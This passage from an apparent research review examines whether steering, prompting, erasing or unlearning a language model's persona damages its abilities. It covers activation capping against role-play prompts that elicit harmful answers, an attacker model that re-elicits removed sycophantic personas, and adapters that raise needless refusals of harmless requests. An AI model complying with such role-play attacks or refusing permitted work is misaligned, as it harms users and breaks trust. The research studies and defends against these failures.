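A proper test would need directions for reasoning as well as for persona. One way to find the reasoning directions is to keep the persona fixed and compare activations on problems the model gets right with those on similar problems it gets wrong. Another is to train probes for the correct answer, as Mallen and colleagues did with Alice and Bob. The persona directions should come from personas whose answers are equally accurate.

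Researchers could then measure the cosines at each layer and compare them with chance. Each activation in Wang's model has 896 numbers, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, and the largest among 100 random pairs would usually be about 0.09. Researchers should also repeat the measurement while the model plays different characters, because Kozlowski and colleagues found that a persona can change the relationship between other directions.

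Even a cosine of zero would not be enough to show independence, given the Big Five results. Researchers would also have to steer the persona, then check that the skill was still there by using new probes and asking for the model's best answer.

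## Does changing the persona change what the model can do?

Several groups have changed a model's personality and then tested its knowledge, reasoning or maths. Some report large losses and others almost none. The losses are hard to interpret because a strong enough push in any direction will stop a network from working properly, even if that direction is unrelated to skill.

### Personality neurons

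*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* covers eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers changed individual neurons, units within a layer that each output one number, instead of adding a direction. They compared how often each neuron was active in text showing a Big Five trait strongly and in text showing its opposite. For example, a neuron active in 60% of outgoing answers and 20% of reserved ones has a difference of 0.4. They assigned a neuron to the trait if its difference was above a threshold.

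To make a model more outgoing, they raised the output h of each neuron that belonged to outgoing text:

h′ = h + α · h_ref

Here h_ref is a reference level for the neuron and α is the strength. They also suppressed the neurons associated with reserved text. Swapping the two groups gave the reserved version, so each of the five traits had two personas, for a total of ten. Each model answered the same questions with and without each persona, always choosing the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

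In the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, personas had consistent effects on two of the six benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and every persona raised the average score by 10.9 to 15.1 points. All four models scored lower with every persona on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Low extraversion lowered the BBH score most, by an average of 39.5 points, from about 62% to 22%. In Llama-3-8B, no persona scored higher than the unsteered model on BBH, long reasoning puzzles (MuSR) or school maths problems (GSM8K).

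The researchers conclude that personality changes how the models think as well as how they write. But outgoing and reserved personalities both lowered BBH scores, whereas one would expect them to have opposite effects if extraversion itself helped or hindered reasoning.

### A link or a disturbance?

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests two reasons why steering can harm a model. The steering direction may overlap with other features, or steering may push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. Only the overlap would count as a link between persona and skill.

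The two should depend differently on the direction and strength of the push. Suppose steering with strength α changes a test score by roughly

aα − bα²

where a measures the link and b the general damage. Reversing the push reverses the effect of the link, but the damage stays. If a is 2 and b is 3, steering towards the trait at strength 1 changes the score by −1, and steering away from it changes the score by −5. The average of the two, −3, is the damage, and half the difference between them, 2, is the link. At half the strength, the changes are +0.25 and −1.75, so a persona that seemed harmful turns out to be slightly helpful. The neuron experiment used both ends of each trait, but the paper reports only one strength.

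Across all models and benchmarks, high openness scored an average of 11.2 points higher than low openness, and high extraversion scored 10.4 points higher than low extraversion. The gaps were 6.5 points for agreeableness and 5.8 for conscientiousness, while high neuroticism scored 1.9 points lower than low neuroticism. The researchers compared these gaps with findings about people, and the direction matched in 14 of 19 comparisons. Chance alone would produce at least that many matches about 3% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't. The count is also hard to check, because the paper gives openness results for eight benchmarks but used only six.

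A less interesting explanation for the gaps is that pushing a model away from its usual character may disturb it more than pushing it further in the same direction. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* that models trained to follow instructions tend to be open, conscientious, agreeable and low in neuroticism by default. For those four traits, the model scores better at the end closer to its default.

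The effects also varied with size among the Qwen2.5 models. Those on BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while those on IFEval stayed large. The researchers suggest that bigger models reason more robustly. However, they relied on earlier work to show that the method induces the traits, and did not report how strongly each model displayed them. The 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning may have held up because the model barely took on the persona.

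### Could the answers have been in the wrong format?

The unsteered scores suggest the benchmarks measured something besides skill. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, the eight models scored between 23% and 31%, while guessing would give 25%. The smallest Qwen model scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter one. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen beat the 7-billion one on every benchmark except IFEval, where it scored 41.4% against 44.6%. Gemma-2-9B did better than Llama-3-8B on four benchmarks but was 13 points behind on GSM8K.

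Results like these can arise when a model gives the right answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. A persona could therefore raise or lower a score by changing the layout or length of the answers. For example, a persona that makes a model write less will help it meet more word limits without making it any better at following instructions.

This could explain the surprising rise on IFEval. The best persona raised Llama-3-8B's score from 39.9% to 62.5%, and amplifying a few personality neurons is unlikely to have taught the model anything. More probably, the model could already follow the instructions and something about its usual answers was lowering its score. A count of the answers that the program failed to read would help to test this, but the paper doesn't give one. Ji and colleagues found the opposite effect with persona prompts, which lowered strict instruction-following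 in all eight of their models.

The researchers also tried choosing personas for each question by taking all those that had correctly answered the most similar question in a reference set. On MuSR, this scored 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for the best fixed setting. But they counted a question as solved if any of the chosen personas got it right, which gives the model several attempts. On a question with four options, two independent random guesses would include the right answer 44% of the time.

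### Keeping the model in its default persona

Lu and colleagues' activation capping is a much gentler intervention. It leaves an activation alone unless its projection on the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default Assistant from other roles, falls below a threshold τ. It then moves the activation just far enough to reach the threshold:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis with length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, and τ is the minimum projection that capping allows. Suppose v is (0.8, 0.6), h is (3, 2) and τ is 5. The projection is 3.6, which is 1.4 below τ, so capping adds 1.4 times v to h. The result is (4.12, 2.84), which has a projection of 5. If τ were 3, capping would leave h unchanged.

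Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with harmful requests. Without capping, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which would take a rate of 80% down to about 32%. Scores hardly changed on IFEval, GSM8K, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the emotional intelligence test EQ-Bench, and some settings improved them slightly.

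The stable scores are partly a result of how the researchers chose the setting. They measured projections in 912,000 replies and tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, combined with different ranges of layers. They then plotted the reduction in harm against the total change on the four benchmarks, and selected a setting that greatly reduced harm and left the benchmark total intact. The best of many settings will usually look a little better on the questions used to choose it than on new ones, and a gain on one benchmark can offset a loss on another in the total. Still, the experiment shows that a good setting exists for these tests.

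It is also weak evidence about the model's skill under a different persona. Lu and colleagues found that practical and technical requests keep a model near the Assistant end of the axis, and most benchmark questions are of that kind. The cap may therefore have had little effect while the model was solving maths problems. A harder test would be to give the model the same problems while it is playing one of the harmful characters, with and without the cap.

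### Telling the model to be an expert

A prompt can change the persona without editing the activations, so any loss of accuracy can't come from forcing the activations to values that the network would never produce itself. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, wrote 12 persona prompts and tested them on six models. Eight prompts described experts in subjects such as maths, coding and writing, and the other four described characters such as a critic or a safety monitor.

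On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona. It fell to 68.0% with the shortest expert prompts and 66.3% with the longest. Playing the role can't easily explain this drop, because an expert should get more questions right. In one example, Mistral-7B had to find the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. With no persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a maths expert persona, it counted only nine qualifying outcomes.

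When the model plays a careless schoolboy, its errors may be part of the role. But a maths expert is supposed to answer correctly, so the expert prompt must have interfered with the model's work. The prompt affected the model's performance rather than its capability, since the model gives the right answer once the prompt is removed.

Long expert prompts had mixed effects on MT-Bench, where a language model marks written answers out of 10. Scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information, 0.60 for science and engineering and 0.40 for reasoning, but fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for maths. The safety monitor prompt also made models refuse more harmful requests.

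Hu and colleagues think the pattern depends on when a model acquires each ability. They argue that persona prompts strengthen the habits of tone, format and refusal learned in later training, at the expense of knowledge from pretraining. That fits the MMLU results, but they seem to have sorted the MT-Bench categories after seeing the scores. They attribute logic in maths problems to pretraining, yet treat the reasoning category, which improved, as a matter of format. The MT-Bench judge also rewards format. They say the science persona added no facts and only laid out the answer in a way the judge preferred.

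As a control, the researchers compared each expert persona with a randomly chosen persona in the expert's own subject. In an ordinary instruction-trained model, the expert generally did better, so the content of the persona mattered. Averaged across two models trained on the worked solutions of R1, a reasoning model, every persona raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert had no real advantage over a random persona. The researchers attribute this gain to the longer prompt. Someone who had tested only the maths expert might have wrongly concluded that acting like a mathematician makes these models reason better.

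### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

Handa and colleagues induced each Big Five trait in three ways: by giving the model examples of the trait in its prompt, by fine-tuning a small set of added weights, and by steering with a difference in means. The table shows their results in percentage points, averaged over the five traits. GAIA is a set of tasks for general assistants.

| Method and model | Change in trait expression | Change in MMLU | Change in GAIA |
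|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, Gemma-2-2B | +69 | −7 | +8 |
| Fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B | +74 | −7 | −6 |
| Steering, Gemma-2-2B | +39 | −26 | −7 |
| Prompting, Llama-3-8B | +65 | −2 | −2 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B | +75 | −1 | +2 |

Steering produced the weakest traits and by far the largest losses on MMLU. The results for individual traits look more like general disruption of the model than a link between those traits and capability. Steering towards conscientiousness lowered MMLU accuracy by 43 points, although conscientious people tend to do well academically. Steering towards agreeableness lowered it by 45 points, which would put this small model below the 25% expected from guessing unless it started above 70%. A model that had only forgotten facts could still guess, so many of its answers were probably unusable.

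The choice of strength helps explain why the results differ from those for activation capping. Handa and colleagues chose the layer and strength that best induced each trait, with no limit on the damage to other abilities. Lu and colleagues took that damage into account when choosing theirs. Each method of choosing made the reported result more likely, so the two experiments can't show how much a given change of persona reduces a model's abilities.

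Each score also came from a single run on a small sample, with 350 questions for MMLU and 53 for GAIA. One GAIA question is worth almost two points, so most of the changes on GAIA come from a few questions. The researchers steered only the smaller model, and the larger model's scores fell much less under the other two methods.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, ran a larger comparison of 23 methods, using two Gemma models and 500 concepts. As they increased the steering strength, the intended effect and the side effects generally grew together. No steering method expressed a concept more strongly than their main prompting method without causing more side effects overall. They drew the concepts from a list of features found inside Gemma models, so the results concern steering in general more than personality.

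### Damage that exams miss

A model can be severely damaged even when its exam score stays stable. *Steering at the Source* studies six personas, including evil, humorous and loser (a character who expects to fail), in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers steered the models towards and away from each persona at a range of strengths. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the trait and on coherence, meaning how much sense it made as a reply to the question.

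The following scores are for single answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers prompted the model to play the persona and also steered it.

| Steering strength | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

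MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the model's text was incoherent. For example, when the humorous model was asked to explain how to recycle household items at a strength of 2.5, its answer was mostly the word "like".

MMLU's multiple-choice format probably explains much of this. An answer can be a single letter, which leaves little room for the small errors that can build up in an essay, where each steered token influences the ones after it. The researchers also steered only the response tokens, so the model read the exam questions without steering.

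Perplexity, which measures how hard text is to predict, was not a reliable warning either. In Qwen2.5-7B, the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered text showed no clear relationship with coherence. Repetition may be one reason, since after ten repeats of "like", another is easy to predict. IFEval scores fell only at steering strengths above those at which coherence collapsed.

Coherence scores have their own weaknesses. The judge's instructions treat hallucination as a sign of incoherence, so they partly penalise the hallucinating persona, one of the six, for succeeding. Three human judges agreed with the model judge 92% of the time about which of two answers was more coherent, but each pair contained one clearly good and one clearly bad answer. Still, judging a case like the recycling answer doesn't require fine distinctions.

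These results weaken an apparent counterexample from *PERSONA*, which reports that personality steering changed MMLU accuracy by at most one point in three models, and that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stayed level or rose by up to three points. This is good evidence that the models could still pick correct answers, but MMLU scores would probably not have fallen if the models had become less able to write a long proof or a working program.

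The damage also depends on where researchers steer. *Steering at the Source* traces the persona mainly to three attention heads, small parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Steering only these heads produced a much stronger trait at the same level of coherence. With coherence scores kept to at least 80, the average humour score in Qwen2.5-7B was 60.7, compared with 17.8 when the researchers steered the whole activation at the usual point. Much of the usual damage is therefore avoidable. The advantage was less consistent for harmful personas, where steering the whole activation sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less. The researchers suggest that harmful behaviour shares some mechanisms with factual reasoning.

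### Controls that would separate the two

Random directions are the most direct check. If adding a random vector lowers accuracy as much as adding a carelessness vector of the same length, the loss has nothing to do with carelessness. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used three such controls while steering four models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. One was a random vector of equal length. Another was computed in the usual way but with shuffled labels, so that each average mixed examples of the behaviour with examples of its opposite.

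*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) argues that networks are much more sensitive to some directions than others. Vectors of equal length therefore aren't always a fair match, so Raj's third control matched them by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated material, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The real directions changed the target behaviour far more than any control did, so the behavioural effects were specific to those directions. To find out whether the accompanying losses are also specific, researchers would need to compare exam scores under real and control vectors that cause the same amount of disturbance.

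Testing both signs and several strengths would show whether the loss behaves like the link or the damage in the formula above. Strengths from different experiments are hard to compare, because a push of the same length could be large in one layer and small in another. Raj therefore divides the length of the push by the typical length of an activation at that layer. If activations there have a typical length of 40, a push of length 8 has a relative strength of 0.2.

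The last control is to compare interventions that produce the same amount of the trait. Otherwise a method can seem harmless because it hardly changes the persona, or harmful because it changes the persona a lot. A method can also do damage without changing the persona. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, researchers steered one model away from gloomy advice and towards stoic advice. The share of stoic replies did not rise, but a judge rated the replies as worse.

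The main experiments used these controls to very different degrees.

| Study | Random comparison | Both signs | Range of strengths | Matched trait expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* | None | Yes | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues, capping | None | Not applicable | Four thresholds | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Mismatched personas | Not applicable | Three prompt lengths | No |
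| Handa and colleagues | None | High traits only | Only to choose a setting | No |
| *Steering at the Source* | Random heads, when deleting heads | Yes | Yes | Yes, between steering sites |
| Raj | Three kinds of vector | Yes | Four in each direction | No, limited the loss instead |

Even with good controls, the cause of a drop in performance can be unclear. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) describes steering a model between personas that represent stages of reasoning. This made Phi-4-reasoning perform worse, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the steering had damaged the model's fluency or introduced a useful persona at the wrong moment. Reading the steered answers would help, as it would in the neuron experiment.

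Some of the disturbance may also come from noise in the vector rather than from the persona itself. A difference in means from ten pairs of answers includes accidental features of those answers along with the trait. If these features are independent across pairs, using 100 pairs reduces their effect on the vector to about a third. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that vectors from larger datasets allowed stronger steering before coherence collapsed.

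Raj's procedure also avoids the selection problem in the capping experiment. Raj sets a limit on the loss of accuracy, chooses the strength that changes the behaviour most within that limit, and then tests that strength on new questions without further adjustment. A setting passes if the behaviour changes reliably and the 95% confidence interval for each of three benchmarks excludes a loss greater than the limit. On the new questions, 37.5% of the chosen settings passed with a limit of one percentage point, 72.7% with a limit of three, and 76.8% with a limit of five.

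The figure for the one-point limit is low partly because of the number of questions. If steering turns 5% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, average accuracy doesn't change. But the confidence interval still extends about 1.6 points either way, so a harmless setting would fail the one-point limit.

Settings that stayed within the limits could still harm abilities outside the three benchmarks. Raj tested for this with GSM8K and ordinary text prediction, neither of which was used to choose the settings, and found that some losses had gone undetected. All three protected benchmarks are multiple-choice, the same format in which MMLU failed to show the humorous model's collapse.

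## Can a persona be removed or transferred while everything else stays the same?

Steering works only while someone applies it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the steering, and a prompt may then bring the old persona back. A lasting change has to alter the weights. Before researchers tried this with personas, they worked on the smaller problem of deleting one property, such as the writer's gender, from the numbers that represent a text.

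### Linear erasure

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the property being removed, then collapses the direction the classifier used, as Liu and colleagues did with speaker directions. One pass is rarely enough because other directions may also carry information about the property, so the method repeats these steps until linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

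Each round of projection removes another dimension from the representation. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' averages, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds. The single projection also disturbed the rest of the space less, as randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbours.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can suffice. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average activation. The proof assumes a convex loss, as the usual losses for training classifiers are. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least as large as its loss at the group's average activation. If all groups have the same average, then giving every example the classifier's output at that average does at least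 as well as the classifier itself.

LEACE makes the smallest edit that brings the averages together, measured by the average squared change. For two groups, the edit is

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where x is the activation, μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the groups' averages and Σ is the covariance matrix. The fraction measures the property along the direction that linear regression would use, and the edit subtracts that amount along the difference in means.

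In an earlier example, the first number in an activation was the trait plus the topic, and the second was the topic alone, so (5, 3) meant a trait of 2 and a topic of 3. If trait and topic vary independently around 0 with equal variance, and both groups cover the same topics, the difference in means points along (1, 0). Collapsing that direction gives (0, 3), so later layers would compute a trait of 0 − 3 = −3. LEACE gives (3, 3), so the trait becomes 0 and the topic stays 3.

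The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier example, only a nonlinear classifier could fully tell the two speakers apart. Both speakers had the same average code, so LEACE would change nothing and that classifier would still be right every time. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural networks instead of linear classifiers to find what to remove, but a different network may still detect information they missed.

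Even a linear score can reveal the property through how it ranks examples. Suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores −3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but a random member of the second outranks a member of the first 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC, which measures ranking, can therefore stay above chance after a perfect linear erasure.

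Erasure can also remove too much. Among the 1,000 imaginary pupils' replies, 98% of the careless ones were wrong and 98% of the careful ones were right. If an activation stored carelessness and error as two numbers, erasing carelessness with LEACE would also remove 92% of the variance in error. The gap between a typical wrong answer and a typical right one would shrink from 1 to 0.04, small enough for a little noise to hide.

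A newer method, SPLINCE, addresses this problem. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) gives its two conditions. The edited activations must have no covariance with the property, and their covariance with a chosen task label, such as whether the answer is wrong, must not change. Both conditions can hold for the pupils, but the directions for carelessness and error are only about two degrees apart. The edit would therefore have to stretch the small remaining difference about 25 times, along with any noise in it.

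*Erasing the Wrong Thing* is mainly about leakage that appears only among examples with the same task label. Suppose some number averages 1 for careless replies with right answers and −1 for careless replies with wrong ones, and the reverse for careful replies. If the four cases are equally common, the number averages 0 for both careless and careful replies, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. But someone who knows which answers are right can still read the persona from it. The paper therefore requires the averages for the two personas to match separately among right answers and among wrong ones.

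### What a new classifier recovers

Adversarial training can also target nonlinear information, because the adversary can be a neural network. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested it on Twitter messages. They trained a network to predict either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the network's representation of the message, and used gradient reversal to train the network to make the adversary fail.

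The adversarial training seemed to work. With sentiment as the task, the adversary's accuracy on race dropped to 49.0%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new classifier, identical in design to the adversary, on the network's codes for the same messages. The new classifier predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time.

| Task | Attribute | New classifier, network trained without an adversary | New classifier, network trained with an adversary |
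|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The code changed throughout the adversary's training, which may be why the adversary missed information that a classifier trained on a fixed code could find. On new messages, the classifier predicted race from the sentiment codes even more accurately, at 59.7%. Using larger adversaries, stronger penalties or several adversaries at once reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. Retrained attackers exposed the same weakness in speech systems.

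Elazar and Goldberg also trained networks without an adversary on unbalanced data, in which one racial group wrote most of the positive messages and another most of the negative ones. A classifier's accuracy at predicting race from the networks' sentiment representations rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. They trained and tested this classifier on balanced data, so it couldn't score well just by detecting sentiment. The networks had apparently stored more about race because race helped to predict sentiment. Training a language model on text in which careless people make more mistakes could link carelessness and mistakes in a similar way.

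The race labels came partly from the words in the messages, so they were closely tied to dialect. The experiment is therefore an extreme case, but it is relevant because wording is also a large part of a persona.

### Unlearning a persona

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, changed a model's weights so that even a direct instruction would no longer bring out a persona. They worked with five: sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts), impolite, apathetic and evil. Each had a desirable counterpart, such as courteous for impolite. Their method, PACE, has four steps:

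1. Have the model answer the same questions under instructions for the persona and for its counterpart, and compute the difference in means between the two sets of answers.
2. Choose a layer where steering against this direction weakens the persona.
3. For each question, record the original model's activation at the last token of the counterpart prompt, just before the answer would begin.
4. Retrain the model so that its activation at the end of the persona prompt becomes more like the recorded one.

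The retraining minimises

L = L_erase + λ · L_anchor

For each question, L_erase is max(0, s − s_c + m), where s is the current projection on the persona direction, s_c is the recorded counterpart's projection and m is a margin. If a rude prompt has a projection of 6, its courteous counterpart has a projection of 2 and the margin is 1, the loss is 5. The loss reaches 0 when the rude prompt's projection falls to 1, and stays at 0 if the projection falls further.

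L_anchor applies to the rest of the activation. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two activations after the persona direction is removed from both. The weight λ sets how much this term counts.

Li and colleagues tested each edited model on 50 new questions, combined with five newly worded instructions for the persona and five for the counterpart. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers converted its ratings to scores from 0 to 100. A forgetting score of 100 means that the judge saw no sign of the persona. General ability is the average of MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B before and after the edit:

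| Persona | Forgetting | Counterpart expressed | Answer quality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 → 100 | 71.9 → 71.1 | 70.2 → 93.0 | 68.7 → 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 → 93.6 | 68.5 → 67.7 | 65.0 → 56.5 | 68.7 → 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 → 100 | 74.6 → 73.6 | 74.1 → 93.2 | 68.7 → 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 → 100 | 78.6 → 76.4 | 73.5 → 91.9 | 68.7 → 64.3 |
| Evil | 64.1 → 100 | 70.5 → 70.4 | 63.7 → 82.3 | 68.7 → 66.1 |

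PACE also worked well on two other models of similar size, with forgetting scores from 75.5 to 100. On three larger models, where the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, the lowest score was 52.8, for sycophancy in Gemma-4-31B.

To remove a persona, an edit has to change more than the persona direction. For sycophancy in Gemma-4-12B, the erasure term alone raised forgetting from 0.2 to 18.3 and the anchor term alone raised it to 14.9, but both together raised it to 59.2. A model can apparently stay sycophantic after an edit reduces its projection on the sycophancy direction.

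Tests of older unlearning methods, which were designed to delete facts or passages, show that a forgetting score can be misleading. In a short trial on the impolite persona, one method made Llama much less likely to reproduce its old rude answers, but the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 because the model wrote new rude answers. Two other methods scored about 74 and 75, but they damaged the model so badly that the judge could rate only 19 and 3 of the 250 answers, respectively.

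PACE's answers were coherent, but some had little content. In one example, a user asked whether to empty an emergency fund to pay a medical bill or negotiate a payment plan. The unedited Llama, playing the impolite persona, mocked the user and then started to explain why emptying the fund was a bad idea. The edited model declined to give personal financial advice and offered to give general guidance, but gave none. Its answer got full marks for forgetting and 50 for quality. A similar non-answer about a mortgage scored 75 for quality, compared with 25 for the flattering original. In both cases, the advice disappeared along with the persona. The researchers picked these examples by position in the test set, so they may not be typical.

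Scores on single tests also changed more than the average ability scores. Removing impoliteness lowered Llama's IFEval score by 10.5 points and Gemma-4-12B's MMLU score by 13.9. PACE trains a model to disregard some instructions in its prompt, which may weaken instruction-following more generally, though Gemma's IFEval score barely changed. In larger models, removing apathy lowered average ability by 11.1 points in Qwen3.8-27B and 12.8 in Gemma-4-31B, while removing sycophancy did not lower it in either model.

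Removing the hallucinating persona from Qwen3.5-9B barely changed its average score on the four benchmarks, because MMLU rose 11.4 points while the other three scores fell. Another unlearning method raised the same model's MMLU score by 17.6 points. Neither method teaches the model facts, so the unedited score probably understated what the model knew, perhaps because of how the model formatted its answers.

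Li and colleagues also checked whether the edit changed how Llama processed the counterpart prompts, which asked for good behaviour. They plotted its activations at the end of 250 persona prompts and 250 counterpart prompts, before and after the edit. For the impolite, apathetic and evil personas, the activations for the persona prompts moved towards those for the counterpart prompts, which stayed roughly in place. For the sycophantic and hallucinating personas, both groups moved. The plots used UMAP, which distorts distances much as t-SNE does, so they can't show how large the shift was. The judge found nearly as much of the good behaviour in the answers as before the edit, but answer quality fell for the hallucinating persona.

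An attacker model could still elicit some of the removed personas. It rewrote the text around each question five times, using Llama's replies to guide each new attempt. When only the worst of the five replies counted, the forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, but stayed above 91 for the other three personas. The edit remained effective over five-turn conversations and, for impoliteness, in four other languages.

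These results come from one training run per setting and cover only two characters at a time, the removed persona and its counterpart. They don't establish whether a model that can no longer be rude can still write a rude character in a story, which would be a fair test of whether everything else stayed the same.

### Personality subnetworks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, took the opposite approach and deleted whatever a persona seemed not to need. They ran a model on a small set of examples of one persona and gave every weight a score:

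score = size of the weight × average size of the activation it multiplies

For each output of a layer, they kept the weights with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. A weight of 0.2 on an input that averages 4 scores 0.8, so it is kept ahead of a weight of 0.5 on an input that averages 1, which scores 0.5. The list of kept weights is called a mask. Making a mask requires no training, and switching personas only requires switching masks.

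They tested masks for the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, a popular scheme that lacks scientific validation. At the best setting, 75% of the attempted switches in Llama-2-13B produced the intended type. But the masks for introverts and extraverts differed in only 1.34% of places on average, and those for intuitive and sensing types in 0.75%, so opposite personas use mostly the same subnetwork. Some of the failures came from types that were hard to tell apart inside the model. Near the top of the network, the activations for INFJ and INFP, which differ by one letter, had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

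To increase the separation, Ye and colleagues compared two personas directly and assigned each weight to the persona for which it mattered more. They measured overlap as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. For power-seeking and wealth-seeking personas, overlap fell from 0.40 to 0.18 with one pruning method and from 0.24 to 0.16 with another. Masks that each keep 40% of the weights, a common setting in the paper, would have an overlap of about 0.25 by chance. Because the method assigns weights so as to keep the masks apart, a lower overlap isn't evidence that the model stores the two personas separately.

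Another experiment suggests that the dimensions of personality aren't separate either. Ye and colleagues applied the INFP mask to Llama-3-8B and then restored one layer component at a time. Restoring a single component near the bottom of the network weakened the INFP pattern on all four dimensions (introversion, intuition, feeling and perceiving). They take this as evidence that the mask identifies parts of the network that cause the persona, which seems right. But a part that affects all four dimensions at once can't be used to adjust just one of them.

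They conclude that pruning largely preserves general ability. MMLU accuracy in Llama-3-8B fell from 37.8% to 36.9% with one method and 36.2% with the other. But guessing scores 25%, so the second method removed an eighth of the unpruned model's 12.8-point lead over chance. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 66.8% with the first method and 65.3% with the second. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they can miss serious damage to longer answers.

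### Trait adapters

An adapter is a small set of weight changes that researchers train separately and add to a model, leaving the original weights intact. *Persona Cartography* (2026) describes adapters that raise or lower each of the Big Five traits, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers can combine them by simple arithmetic:

W′ = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

Here W is a weight matrix of the original model, each ΔW is one adapter's change to it, and each s is a scale. A scale of 0.5 halves the change, and a negative scale reverses it.

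To train an adapter, the researchers wrote a short description of a character who is high or low on one trait and average on the others. A larger model wrote good and bad examples of the character's answers, and the smaller model learned to prefer the good ones. It then trained on its own reflections and conversations in character.

In Llama-3.1-8B, every adapter changed its own trait more than any other, which was often not true of the steering vectors of Bhandari and colleagues. Reversing an adapter that raised a trait lowered that trait. Combining an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion left those two traits close to the levels each adapter had produced alone. The other three traits also changed, and the effects of the separate adapters predicted their final levels poorly.

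Strong combinations also reduced ability. With five adapters combined, one for each trait, Llama's MMLU score held up fairly well until the scales added up to about 2, an average of only 0.4 of each adapter's trained strength. Beyond that, the score tended to fall, by amounts that depended on the adapters. Larger models lost less ability.

The researchers also trained a control adapter with the same procedure, but with a description instructing the model not to vary on any of the five traits. This adapter should have changed nothing, but it changed several behaviours. For example, when a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, the control altered how often Llama apologised by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. If the researchers had compared the high-agreeableness adapter only with the unedited model, they would have attributed the whole effect to agreeableness.

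The researchers looked for this unwanted part in the weights. They ran PCA on the ten trait adapters and the unedited model, and found one component that separated that model from all ten adapters. The training procedure seemed to have added this component regardless of trait. But when they shifted the adapters along it to correct for it, the adapters no longer expressed their traits. Either the component contained part of what made the adapters work, or the shift disrupted them in some other way.

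Changing a trait also changed which requests the model refused. Lower agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests. This may partly reflect the trait itself, because the description of agreeableness included altruism. Higher agreeableness made the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Adding the adapter for high conscientiousness kept most of the improvement in refusing harmful requests while avoiding most of the needless refusals.

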